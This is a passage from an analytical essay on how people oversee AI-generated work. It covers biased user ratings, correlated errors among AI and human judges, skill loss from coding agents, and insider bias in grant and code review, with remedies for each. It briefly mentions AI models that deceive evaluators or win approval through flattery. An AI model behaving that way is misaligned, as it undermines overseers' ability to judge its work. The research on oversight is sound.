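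The conversations that people rate may also be unusual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or bad. If both extremes are overrepresented, the average rating could be about right even though mediocre answers hardly appear.

Thumbs-down ratings may also miss some serious failures. In user tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons to report unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When the problem seemed harmful or technical, some first looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded votes. An overseer who looks only at thumbs-down ratings could therefore see many complaints about irrelevant answers but few about dangerous ones.

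The error can be very large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34% quality when the corrected estimate was 83%. If satisfaction alone determined whether users responded, a gap that size would require dissatisfied users to respond about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. Morandi and Viswanathan took the figures from an earlier filing of their own, so the figures show what can happen, not what is typical. The ratings here made quality look too low, the opposite of the 75% example, and an overseer who sees only the ratings can't tell in which direction they are biased.

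### Why reweighting often fails

The usual correction is to divide people into groups and weight each group by its true size. Suppose half of an AI tool's use is coding, where 60% of answers satisfy users, and half is writing, where 90% do. True satisfaction is 75%. If 10% of coders and 2% of writers respond, the raw average is 65%, because coders supply most of the ratings. Weighting the two groups equally corrects the average to 75%.

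Reweighting works only if, within each group, people's verdicts are unrelated to whether they respond. If half of the users in each group are satisfied and they respond three times as often as the others, 75% of the ratings in each group will be positive, so the reweighted average will also be 75% instead of 50%. Using finer groups helps only if they capture the reason people don't respond. An overseer can record whether someone was writing code or an essay, but not whether they left because the answer disgusted them.

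Morandi and Viswanathan tested more elaborate corrections on a public dataset of AI answers, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating which users would respond. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical models were still off by 22 to 33 points with little outside information about response rates, but by only 4 to 13 points when the researchers supplied approximate rates.

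They argue that a company can get the necessary information from its own feedback data. That seems too optimistic, because the number of thumbs up and thumbs down depends on response rates as well as quality. Suppose 10,000 answers receive 30 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. Half of the answers could be good, with satisfied users responding at 0.6% and dissatisfied users at 1.2%. The same counts would fit equally well if 90% were good and the response rates were 0.33% and 6%.

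A better solution is to choose users at random and persuade most of them to answer, paying them if necessary. If 80% of a random sample respond and 75% of those are satisfied, then between 60% and 80% of the whole sample must be satisfied, whatever the others think. If only 10% respond and 75% of those are satisfied, the share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 97.5%. A hundred answers from a sample of 125 can therefore be more informative than thousands of voluntary ratings. Even ratings from every user would measure what pleases users, which can include flattery.

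### People who finished, stayed or replied

The formula also applies to how people come to know the material, with r as the chance that someone does. Kim and colleagues' readers had finished their novels by choice, so they probably liked them more than the average person would. This shouldn't matter much for their judgments of whether a summary matched the book, because someone who gave up on a novel in boredom would have the same view of who married whom. It would matter if an overseer asked whether an AI summary made the book sound too exciting, because the people most likely to say yes would have stopped reading.

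Users who stay with a product are a more worrying group. Suppose a fault affects 20% of users, and 60% of those users leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. Only 10% of the remaining users are affected, so the fault looks half as common as it was. If an AI agent then proposes a change that makes the fault slightly worse, the people who would have objected most strongly have already left. The company could still ask those who left recently, since they know the product almost as well as those who stayed.

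The maintainers in METR's study had answered a cold email. A maintainer who is tired of AI-written code might reply to show how bad it is, and one who likes AI tools might reply out of interest, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The size of the bias depends on how much maintainers differ. If half of them would accept 50% of the changes and half would accept 30%, the true average is 40%. If the strict ones were twice as likely to reply, a large study would report about 37%, a modest error. But where METR had only one maintainer for a project, that person's judgments determined the project's whole result.

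### How many independent opinions a group is worth

An overseer who recruits ten insiders doesn't necessarily get ten independent opinions. If the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of p, then n evaluators are worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)p)

independent ones. Averaging many verdicts removes the mistakes that people make separately but leaves the mistakes they make together. With p = 0.3, ten evaluators count as about 2.7 independent ones and a hundred count as about 3.3. No group, however large, can be worth more than 1/p.

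In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

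People did better in a rough comparison. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found that they were as informative as 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But the labels came from a pool, and the analysis didn't follow particular people from item to item, so it couldn't detect habits that some people shared.

People trained in one community probably tend to make the same mistakes. They read the same books and documentation and learn from the same senior members, so they can all pick up the same error from the documentation. They also learn which questions are not worth asking. People who keep questioning the community's assumptions may leave or never join, which would make the remaining members more alike.

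AI judges from the same model family seem to share more errors than judges from different families, but the difference is sometimes small. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. People from different communities may likewise share more blind spots than an overseer expects.

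It is still worth looking for people who learned the material in different ways. Three evaluators with a correlation of p = 0.1 are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, while ten with p = 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8. For a change to a database, one maintainer and one person who runs it every day may therefore be a better panel than several maintainers. To check whether they are, the overseer has to estimate p from cases with known answers.

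### New material that nobody knows

New code has no long-time readers. A person who writes it knows it well, but when AI writes it, there may be nobody who does. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much of the author's knowledge people still have when they use an AI chat tool.

The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with the chat tool, and read only the description of a third. Everyone's code had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted four errors in each participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them. Participants did not know beforehand that they would be asked to do this.

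| | Code written alone | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time to check the program | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked errors that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People checked code they had written themselves more accurately than unfamiliar code and in half the time, which is unusually direct evidence that knowing the material helps. But this evidence comes from people checking their own work, which they can often remember. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code from memory, compared with 34% in the code they wrote with AI. A reviewer who knows the project but did not write the change would have less to remember.

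Participants who used AI kept about 60% of an author's advantage in finding errors and saved ten minutes of programming. For a short program that somebody will check once, this seems worthwhile. But the check came soon after the programming, and each program was a single method. The chat tool also ran a fairly weak model, so people often had to correct or rework its code. Ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described it as "a problem for my future self."

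People seem to learn less when they use coding agents, which edit the files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, randomly giving each student either an agent or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code. Afterwards the students answered questions about their own code without seeing it, such as which functions it contained and what a particular part was for. Those who had used the agent built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions.

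All the students then had to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent users did worse. They still preferred the agent, mainly because it was quick and easy to use.

The study also suggests that an overseer can no longer find insiders just by looking up who submitted the code. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as the stronger students' but understood it less well. A developer's name on a file used to be good evidence that the developer had once understood it, but the overseer may now have to ask them to explain it.

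### Fewer people learning to check

AI assistance can also interfere with learning the general skills that future insiders will need. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

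The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that checking AI work depends on most. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned.

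How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven others, who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more interested in learning.

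The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last. The participants also used a chat assistant, and Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) predicts a larger effect for agents. The student results in the study by Balepur and colleagues are consistent with that prediction, though the questions were about the students' own code rather than a general skill.

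Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The problem disappeared on a platform where the researchers could record participants' screens. An overseer who pays strangers to learn a codebase and check it faces the same risk, and may get another AI's opinion instead of theirs.

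### What a team stops knowing

Large projects depend on knowledge that no single person has. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) distinguishes two ways a team can lose this knowledge when AI writes code faster than developers can read it, even if the code is excellent. A team builds up cognitive debt when it no longer understands how its system works, and intent debt when nobody has recorded why the system is the way it is.

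Intent debt particularly harms oversight by insiders, because a maintainer can remember why an idea failed only if a person once considered it. If an agent tries three designs overnight and keeps one, the reasons for rejecting the other two may exist only in a log that nobody reads. Saving a short explanation of each important decision would take little effort, but someone would still have to check that the explanation is true.

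Practitioners' accounts collected in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggest that the loss can go unnoticed as long as the code works and the tests pass. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) adds that problems in AI-written code often become visible only when someone other than the person who prompted the AI has to extend it. It also notes that no study has yet traced which practices prevent the loss outside classrooms.

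Code review is a plausible remedy because the Microsoft study suggests that reviewers get to know a file within a few reviews. Reading AI-written code therefore gives people some of the context they will need for later checks. Letting an agent merge its own changes saves reviewing time now but leaves no one who knows the code later. Reviewers gain this knowledge only if they work out why a change is right, not if they approve it because the tests passed.

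It is probably impractical for people to understand everything a project's agents write, but the team can decide which parts matter most, such as those that handle payments or passwords, and make sure that at least two people know each of them. For the rest, the team faces the full context cost C again whenever something goes wrong, which may be while it is urgently fixing a fault in code that nobody has read.

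### Facts that evaluators know and models do not

What people already know helps them oversee a model only if it includes something the model lacks or gets wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that such knowledge probably contributed to the success of Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people and a chat model together did better than either alone.

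The new evidence is the length of the conversations. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 against 5.8. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations should have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

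A rough calculation shows that this strategy would be enough to produce the 75.4% that people scored with the model. The questions had four options. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, their unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they then accepted the model's answer to the other 57%, and the model was right on 65.6% of those, as it was overall, they would score about 80%. They could therefore have scored 75.4% without being able to tell when the model was wrong.

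The message counts are weaker evidence than they look, though. People probably ask more about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so the same pattern could appear even if questioning helped. The explanation also doesn't fit the half of the experiment that used questions about short stories. There, the number of messages wasn't significantly related to accuracy, yet people with the model still beat the model alone by ten points.

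The argument that the strategy will help less as models improve is stronger. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of both the questions they can answer and those they can't, the strategy beats the model by k(1 − m). With k = 43%, the gain is about 15 percentage points for a model that is right 65.6% of the time and about 2 points for one that is right 95% of the time. The gain is zero if the model knows everything its evaluators know.

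This applies most clearly to facts that are in books or on the internet. But even a better model can't know about a private conversation that a maintainer remembers until somebody writes it down. The same is true of what a user wanted. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that saw a user's feedback fixed the problem it described more often than models that revised the answer without it. Yet in most settings an AI judge preferred the answers written without the feedback. A developer who relied on that judge could have concluded that the users had nothing to contribute.

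### Checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with questions that participants probably could not answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%.

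In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, using questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still significantly below the model's own 75%. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different, but they did better on questions where the model's original answer was wrong.

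Participants overcame a wrong original answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. People without special knowledge can evidently find some errors this way, but doing so would be much harder with a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives them skilfully.

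In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched online for about 20 minutes, which came to roughly 16 hours of research per person. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of points to investigate. The people with the list scored 73% and the others 74%, no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

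The research even made people more confident in the AI's answer when that answer was wrong. This suggests confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports their existing beliefs. An explanation can contain several true statements and one false one, and a person who confirms the true ones may trust the conclusion more. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect.

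Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. With ten people this could be chance, but seeing the AI's answer may also pull evaluators towards the same verdict, which would raise the lowest scores and lower the highest. If so, their errors would also be more correlated, and a panel of them would be worth fewer independent opinions.

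All of the freelancers wrote down a first guess, and that wasn't enough to protect them. It may work better to let people finish their own research before they see the AI's conclusion. A code reviewer has to see the code, but can read it before reading the AI's description of what it does and why it is correct. Trust in the name on the patch was part of the reason nevets missed the deleted kernel marker.

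The experiments don't show how people who already know the material would have done. Some of the freelancers had professional experience in medicine or law, which made no significant difference to their results. But the analysis combined all four subjects, so averaging could easily have hidden a surgeon's advantage on the surgery questions. A better test would give the same AI answers to people who know the particular material and people who don't, and compare how often each group accepts wrong answers.

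## Insiders judging work close to their own

A surgeon would probably catch more wrong AI answers about surgery than a layperson would, but could also have reasons to prefer one answer to another. People who have spent years learning a field usually have a stake in it. They may want their speciality to attract money, for example, or dislike a rival method. Insider bias is a tendency to judge work close to one's own more kindly or more harshly than it deserves. An overseer can avoid some of this bias by asking people who have no stake, but they usually know less about the work.

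The economist Danielle Li measured the effects of reviewers' knowledge and bias at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists decide which medical research to fund. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she concluded that reviewers who worked in an applicant's area were both better informed and more biased, and that their knowledge slightly outweighed their bias.

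### When biased advice is worth following

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an earlier draft of the study, explains the trade-off with a model. A committee must approve or reject a project without knowing its quality. If it rejects the project, it gets an alternative worth U, which is more than the average project is worth. A reviewer has some information about the project's quality, which is more precise if the project is related to the reviewer's own work. But the reviewer also gains B if the committee approves a related project, whatever its quality. The reviewer then gives advice that nobody can verify, and loses nothing by giving it.

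A reviewer with this stake recommends any related project whose expected quality is above U − B, while the committee would set the cutoff at U. The committee knows this but still follows the advice as long as the recommended projects are better than the alternative on average. Once B passes a certain threshold, they no longer are, so the committee ignores the reviewer and approves nothing. Asking for a detailed score instead of a yes or no doesn't help, because a reviewer who wants the project approved will give whatever score achieves that.

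For example, suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, that the alternative is worth 70, and that an insider sees the quality perfectly. The insider approves everything above 70 − B. Compared with always choosing the alternative, the average gain per project is

(450 − B²/2)/100.

The 450 comes from approving projects worth more than 70. The B²/2 comes from approving projects worth between 70 − B and 70, which are worse than the alternative.

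| Insider's bias (B) | Approves quality above | Average quality of approved projects | Average gain from following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 85 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 80 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 50 | 75 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 65 | −3.5 |

An impartial outsider who can tell only whether quality is above 50 provides a gain of 2.5. The insider is therefore the better adviser as long as B is below 20. At 20, both approve the same projects. A better-informed outsider, who could tell whether quality is above 60, would provide a gain of 4.0 and beat any insider with a bias of more than 10. How much bias an overseer should tolerate therefore depends on how much the available outsiders know.

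The loss from bias grows with the square of the bias, so doubling the bias from 10 to 20 raises the loss from 0.5 to 2.0. It makes sense to worry much more about the few insiders with a large stake than about the mild preferences that nearly everyone has.

The formula also applies to an insider biased against the work. Someone who approves only projects above 80 provides the same gain of 4.0 as someone who approves everything above 60. But an overseer is more likely to discover the second person's mistakes, because weak projects that go ahead can fail in public.

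### Related reviewers at NIH

Li's data covered 93,558 applications for NIH's main research grant, which averages about $1.7 million over three to five years. She treated an applicant and a reviewer as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations, so committees might favour related applicants simply because those applicants are better scientists.

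To deal with this, Li used the fact that committees have both permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who come as needed. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants in the same meeting who were cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. If both kinds of member cite equally good applicants, any difference in success comes from having a more influential person in the room who knows the area.

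Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished some of the research, and they tend to publish it even if NIH turns them down. She therefore counted citations to papers each applicant published on the application's topic within about a year of the meeting. Papers published that early are unlikely to have depended on the grant.

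Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 3% of the average chance of 21.4%. Permanent members also made committees more responsive to quality. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality, equal to 51 citations, raised the chance of funding by 1.6 percentage points if one permanent member had cited the applicant, compared with 0.7 points if one temporary member had.

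Among applications for new projects, an additional related permanent member raised the chance of funding by 1.9 points for the best quarter and lowered it by 0.8 points for the worst quarter, although the second estimate is quite uncertain. Favouritism alone would have helped weak and strong applicants alike. But when Li compared the same applicants across different meetings, even the weakest quarter gained about 0.4 points from each additional related reviewer, which looks more like favouritism.

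Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants related to permanent members as unrelated. About 2,500 funding decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2.7% fewer papers and 3.1% fewer citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) presents this as a loss of around 3% from excluding closely linked reviewers.

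A loss of 3% is small, but even the unrelated reviewers at NIH were working scientists on a committee devoted to the same broad subject. Replacing them with people who knew nothing about the subject would presumably have caused a much larger loss. An overseer choosing between a project's maintainer and a general programmer is somewhere between these two cases.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If scientists tend to cite established colleagues whether or not their work is good, a committee that favours those colleagues will appear to have chosen well. Li acknowledges that this would make her underestimate the bias. NIH destroys reviewers' individual scores after each meeting, so she had to infer their influence from the committees' decisions.

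The 3% also doesn't include the effect on people who expect unfair treatment. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li points out that researchers who think NIH is biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. The American Economic Association also reports her concern that a field could discourage students from entering if it looks like a club.

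### Evaluators who are harsher on work they know

Bias at NIH favoured related work, but an experiment at a US medical school found a bias against it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) is based on a competition the researchers helped to run for research ideas about endocrine disease, which affects the body's hormones. The competition attracted 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the university, only some of whom had published on the disease, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, giving 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

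Each evaluator scored a proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. To measure how close the proposal was to the evaluator's own work, Boudreau and colleagues compared the standard medical keywords for the proposal and the evaluator's publications. The closest evaluators scored proposals an estimated 1.1 points lower than the most distant evaluators did, or 0.86 points lower after accounting for some people giving lower scores in general. Because the researchers assigned proposals at random, the difference can't be due to specialists receiving worse proposals.

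A one-point difference can change who wins. Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators' scores, instead of everyone's, moved the average proposal by 32 places out of 150. Some of that movement is chance, because an average of fewer scores is less reliable. Still, an overseer comparing two AI-written changes, one reviewed by the code's maintainer and the other by someone who doesn't know the code, could easily choose the wrong one. Subtracting each reviewer's average score would help with reviewers who are strict about everything, but not with those who are strict only about work they know.

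Boudreau and colleagues considered whether evaluators were marking down their competitors. That might have produced particularly harsh scores for the closest proposals, or for those that were both close and novel. They found neither pattern, and the effect did not differ significantly by seniority or sex. They think it more likely that specialists notice more problems. Any medical researcher may see a proposal's promise, but someone needs to know the methods to realise that the experiment won't work.

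That explanation is plausible, but the evidence against self-interest is weaker than it sounds. The estimates for novelty, seniority and sex were imprecise enough to hide sizeable differences. If everyone is a little harder on competitors, and harder still on closer ones, scores would fall steadily with closeness, as the researchers found. The experiment also didn't measure how good the proposals were, so the specialists' lower scores could have been more accurate or could have come from finding faults that didn't matter.

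Scores also fell sharply for the most novel fifth of proposals, after rising with novelty at first. The researchers measured novelty by how many of a proposal's two-keyword combinations had never appeared together in the medical literature. This result is less secure than the one about closeness, because researchers can't assign novelty at random. It covers only 689 of the reviewer-proposal pairs, and without adjustments for topic, author and presentation, the overall link between novelty and scores was small and not statistically significant.

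The penalty for novelty did not depend significantly on how close evaluators were to the work. If that result is right, using more distant evaluators wouldn't solve the problem. Both insiders and outsiders might give low scores to an AI system that finds an unfamiliar but better solution.

A 2016 study led by Stephen Gallo, described in Krisch's *Tough Crowd*, found that the harshest critiques often come from the reviewers who know their fields best, although seniority can also affect their judgment.

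### Specialists and generalists at NASA

*Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 354 people rated 101 designs for a robotic arm on Astrobee, a free-flying robot that NASA uses on the International Space Station. The evaluators were specialists in the field concerned, people from neighbouring fields, and people whose expertise spanned several fields. Those with broad expertise gave the designs higher ratings for novelty than the specialists did, but similar ratings for feasibility. People from neighbouring fields gave higher ratings for both.

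The specialists may have been right to see less novelty, because they were more likely to have seen similar designs. The ratings alone don't show whether they were right, but the evaluators' 3,007 comments reveal more about how they reached their ratings. Evaluators first asked whether a design could work, and then whether it would improve the system. According to *Evaluating Architectural Innovations*, a summary of the research by one of the authors, specialists tended to consider novelty and feasibility separately, while people with broader expertise could see how a new idea might make the whole system work better.

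*Beyond feasibility filters* recommends having specialists screen out designs that won't work, then asking people with broad expertise which of the rest are worth pursuing. This would suit AI work that affects several parts of an organisation. A database maintainer could say whether an AI agent's redesign would lose data, and someone who has worked on both the database and the products that use it could say whether the redesign is worth having. The screening question should be narrow, because if the maintainer can reject anything that seems unpromising, the second group will never see designs that look unpromising to a specialist but are worth pursuing.

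### What decides the direction of the bias

The NIH and medical school results differ partly because the researchers defined closeness differently. Li counted applicants as related if reviewers had cited their work. Reviewers usually cite work they found useful, so they probably respected these applicants' research. The medical school study used shared keywords, which also connect rivals and people who study the same disease but distrust each other's methods.

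How approval would affect the reviewer also matters. A grant to someone in the reviewer's speciality can bring that field attention and money. In a guide for applicants that Li quotes, one NIH reviewer described thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." But if the applicant and the reviewer are racing to make the same discovery, the grant could help the applicant get there first.

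NIH reviewers also knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, so they could support people they liked. The medical school's reviewers knew only what was in the proposal, which may have made it easier to find fault.

People may favour those who think as they do, even when they have nothing to gain. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, examined reviews of nearly 8,000 neuroscience papers submitted to PLOS ONE, a journal that asks only whether the science is sound. They measured how many steps of co-authorship separated each reviewer from a paper's authors. Each step closer added about 0.11 points to the rating, on a scale from 1 to 4. Very distant reviewers gave lower ratings than moderately distant ones, although neither group had much reason to help the authors. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore suspect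 that much of the effect comes from schools of thought, whose members agree about what counts as good evidence.

A maintainer who strongly prefers one style of programming may judge an AI's code by that preference, even with no personal interest in the result. Removing an author's friends from the list of reviewers won't prevent this bias, so an overseer would need reviewers from different schools of thought.

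Authors can also influence the direction of the bias, because many journals let them suggest reviewers. In a 2006 comparison at ten biomedical journals, Sara Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers suggested by authors wrote reviews of about the same quality as reviewers chosen by editors, but were more likely to recommend acceptance. The suggested reviewers may have been the authors' friends, shared their views, or both.

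The person who set an AI agent to work often knows best who could check its output, but has the same reasons as an author to choose a sympathetic reviewer. Insiders are hard to find, so ignoring that person's suggestions would be wasteful. A reasonable compromise is to let them suggest several names, have someone else choose among those, and add at least one reviewer who wasn't on the list. Deliberate agreements to approve each other's work need stronger safeguards.

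### Disclosure, blinding and factual reports

The simplest remedy is to ask insiders what they stand to gain or lose. Suppose that half of the insiders in the worked example are impartial and half have a bias of 40. An overseer who can't tell them apart and follows everyone's advice gains only 0.5 on average. If the insiders disclose their interests, the overseer can follow the impartial ones and ignore the others, for an average gain of 2.25. Replacing the biased half with the outsider who can tell whether quality is above 50 raises the average gain to 3.5.

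However, disclosure doesn't make biased insiders more useful. The committee in Li's model already knows how biased the reviewer is and can only decide whether to listen. An overseer may also misjudge the direction of the bias. Someone who declares that they work on the same problem might be a supporter or a rival, and discounting their praise would be a mistake if they are usually too harsh.

Blinding, which means hiding who did the work, prevents reviewers from favouring friends or punishing enemies. It didn't stop the medical school's evaluators from marking down proposals close to their own work, because they could still see what each proposal was about. Hiding the author can also remove useful information. A maintainer may know that a certain contributor often forgets to handle errors, and check for that. But the name on the Linux patch with the missing marker misled its reviewer. Reviewers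 could therefore judge the work without the name first, then see whether knowing it changes their minds. If they record both verdicts, the overseer can see what difference the name made.

A third remedy is to ask insiders for facts and let someone else decide. Bias does so much damage in Li's model because nobody can verify the reviewer's message. But others can verify a maintainer's statement that a function is still in use, or that the project rejected the same design in 2023. "This doesn't fit our architecture" is much harder to verify, and an insider with a strong preference can easily use it to disguise that preference.

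Insiders can still leave facts out, for example by listing a proposed change's faults without mentioning that the current code has the same ones. The overseer can make this harder by asking every reviewer the same questions, including "What is the strongest argument against your recommendation?" Written evidence takes time, as the people who checked summaries of novels found, so it's best to ask for it where the stakes are high or the insider has a clear interest in the outcome.

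Two insiders with opposite interests can be more useful than one. For example, if a supporter approves everything above 60 and a rival approves only what is above 80, any work they both approve is worth having, and any work they both reject is worse than the alternative. They disagree about the 20% of projects between 60 and 80, which on average are worth exactly as much as the alternative. Relying on either insider alone provides a gain of 4.0. If the overseer uses both and pays for a thorough, impartial check of the disputed 20%, the gain rises to 4.5, the same as if a perfectly informed, unbiased person had checked everything.

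Real insiders make mistakes, so their agreement would be less reliable than this. It is also difficult to find two people who know the same material, and harder to find two with opposite interests. The method is most practical in large fields with competing schools, such as areas of mathematics where mathematicians judge their rivals' proofs.

### Insiders with a stake in AI

None of these studies asked people to judge AI work, so their estimates don't show how large insider bias would be there. People checking AI work could have much stronger interests than a scientist's loyalty to a speciality. A translator who checks machine translations may fear losing work if the verdict is good. An engineer whose promotion depends on introducing an AI agent has a reason to judge it favourably, as do the staff of the company that sells it, who may also know it best. In Kellogg Insight's article, Li describes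 the same problem with drug company representatives, who know a lot about their products but want doctors to prescribe them. She also says that in financial regulation the harm from bias may well exceed the value of expertise, but that nobody knows whether it does.

The size of an insider's stake also depends on what the overseer asks. A verdict on one translated page will hardly affect a translator's career, so the translator has little reason to be dishonest about it, but a recommendation on whether the company should adopt machine translation could end that career. An overseer can therefore rely more on insiders' judgments of individual pieces of work than on their opinion of the technology, and can use many such judgments to decide whether to adopt it. This protection weakens if the insiders know how the overseer will use the results.

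Asking for comparisons may also help. If two AI systems have each written a version of the same change, accepting either one would affect the maintainer's job in much the same way, so the bias applies equally to both and shouldn't influence which one the maintainer prefers. A comparison can't show whether the better version is good enough to use, but it's a sound way to choose between systems.

When reviewers judge whether AI work is good enough, an overseer can mix in comparable work by people and hide which is which, as METR did with code. Maintainers who are strict about all work close to their own will then be equally strict about both kinds, so the comparison will still be fair. Reviewers who dislike AI can distort the comparison only if they can recognise AI work, though many probably can.

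An overseer can measure this dislike by telling a randomly chosen half of the reviewers which work came from AI. In the worked example, an unbiased insider approves 30% of projects. If insiders approved 30% of the AI's work without knowing its origin and 20% when they knew, they would be requiring 10 extra points of quality, and the overseer would lose 0.5 per project as a result. Real quality isn't spread as evenly as in the example, so converting approval rates to points would be less exact.

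A lower approval rate for code that reviewers know is AI-written doesn't prove prejudice. They may have learned that such code tends to contain faults they can't see at first glance, in which case it's sensible to demand more from it. To find out, the overseer could follow up the AI work that reviewers approved only when they didn't know its origin. If it causes more trouble than comparable work by people, the reviewers had good reason to be wary.

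## Getting busy insiders to check with care

Insiders already know the material, but checking AI work still takes time from their other work. Lamb writes that new submissions now take so much of his time that long-time contributors to Apache DataFusion often wait weeks for his reviews, and that larger improvements are progressing slowly. An overseer therefore has to get some of an insider's time and make sure the insider uses it to check the work rather than simply approve it.

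### Rationing attention at DataFusion

DataFusion's queue grew to 500 open pull requests in 2026, and the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to feel he owed every newcomer a review, because opening a pull request took effort and showed commitment to the project. Once a short prompt to an AI agent could produce one, he found he was often giving a change more attention than its sender had.

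The project responded by limiting contributors without write access to three open pull requests each. It also asked AI agents to submit only with meaningful human oversight. Lamb began closing pull requests much sooner when the sender didn't answer comments or pasted in an agent's replies. The automatic tests now run on contributors' own GitHub accounts and start within minutes, whereas before they sometimes took more than seven hours to start.

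Of these measures, the limit of three probably helps checking the most, because contributors have to decide which of their changes matter most and explain why, which a maintainer would otherwise have to do. Lamb also sends more changes back. Several rounds of this cut one submission from over 1,200 lines to 191 and made it much clearer what the code did, so the next person to check it had far less to read.

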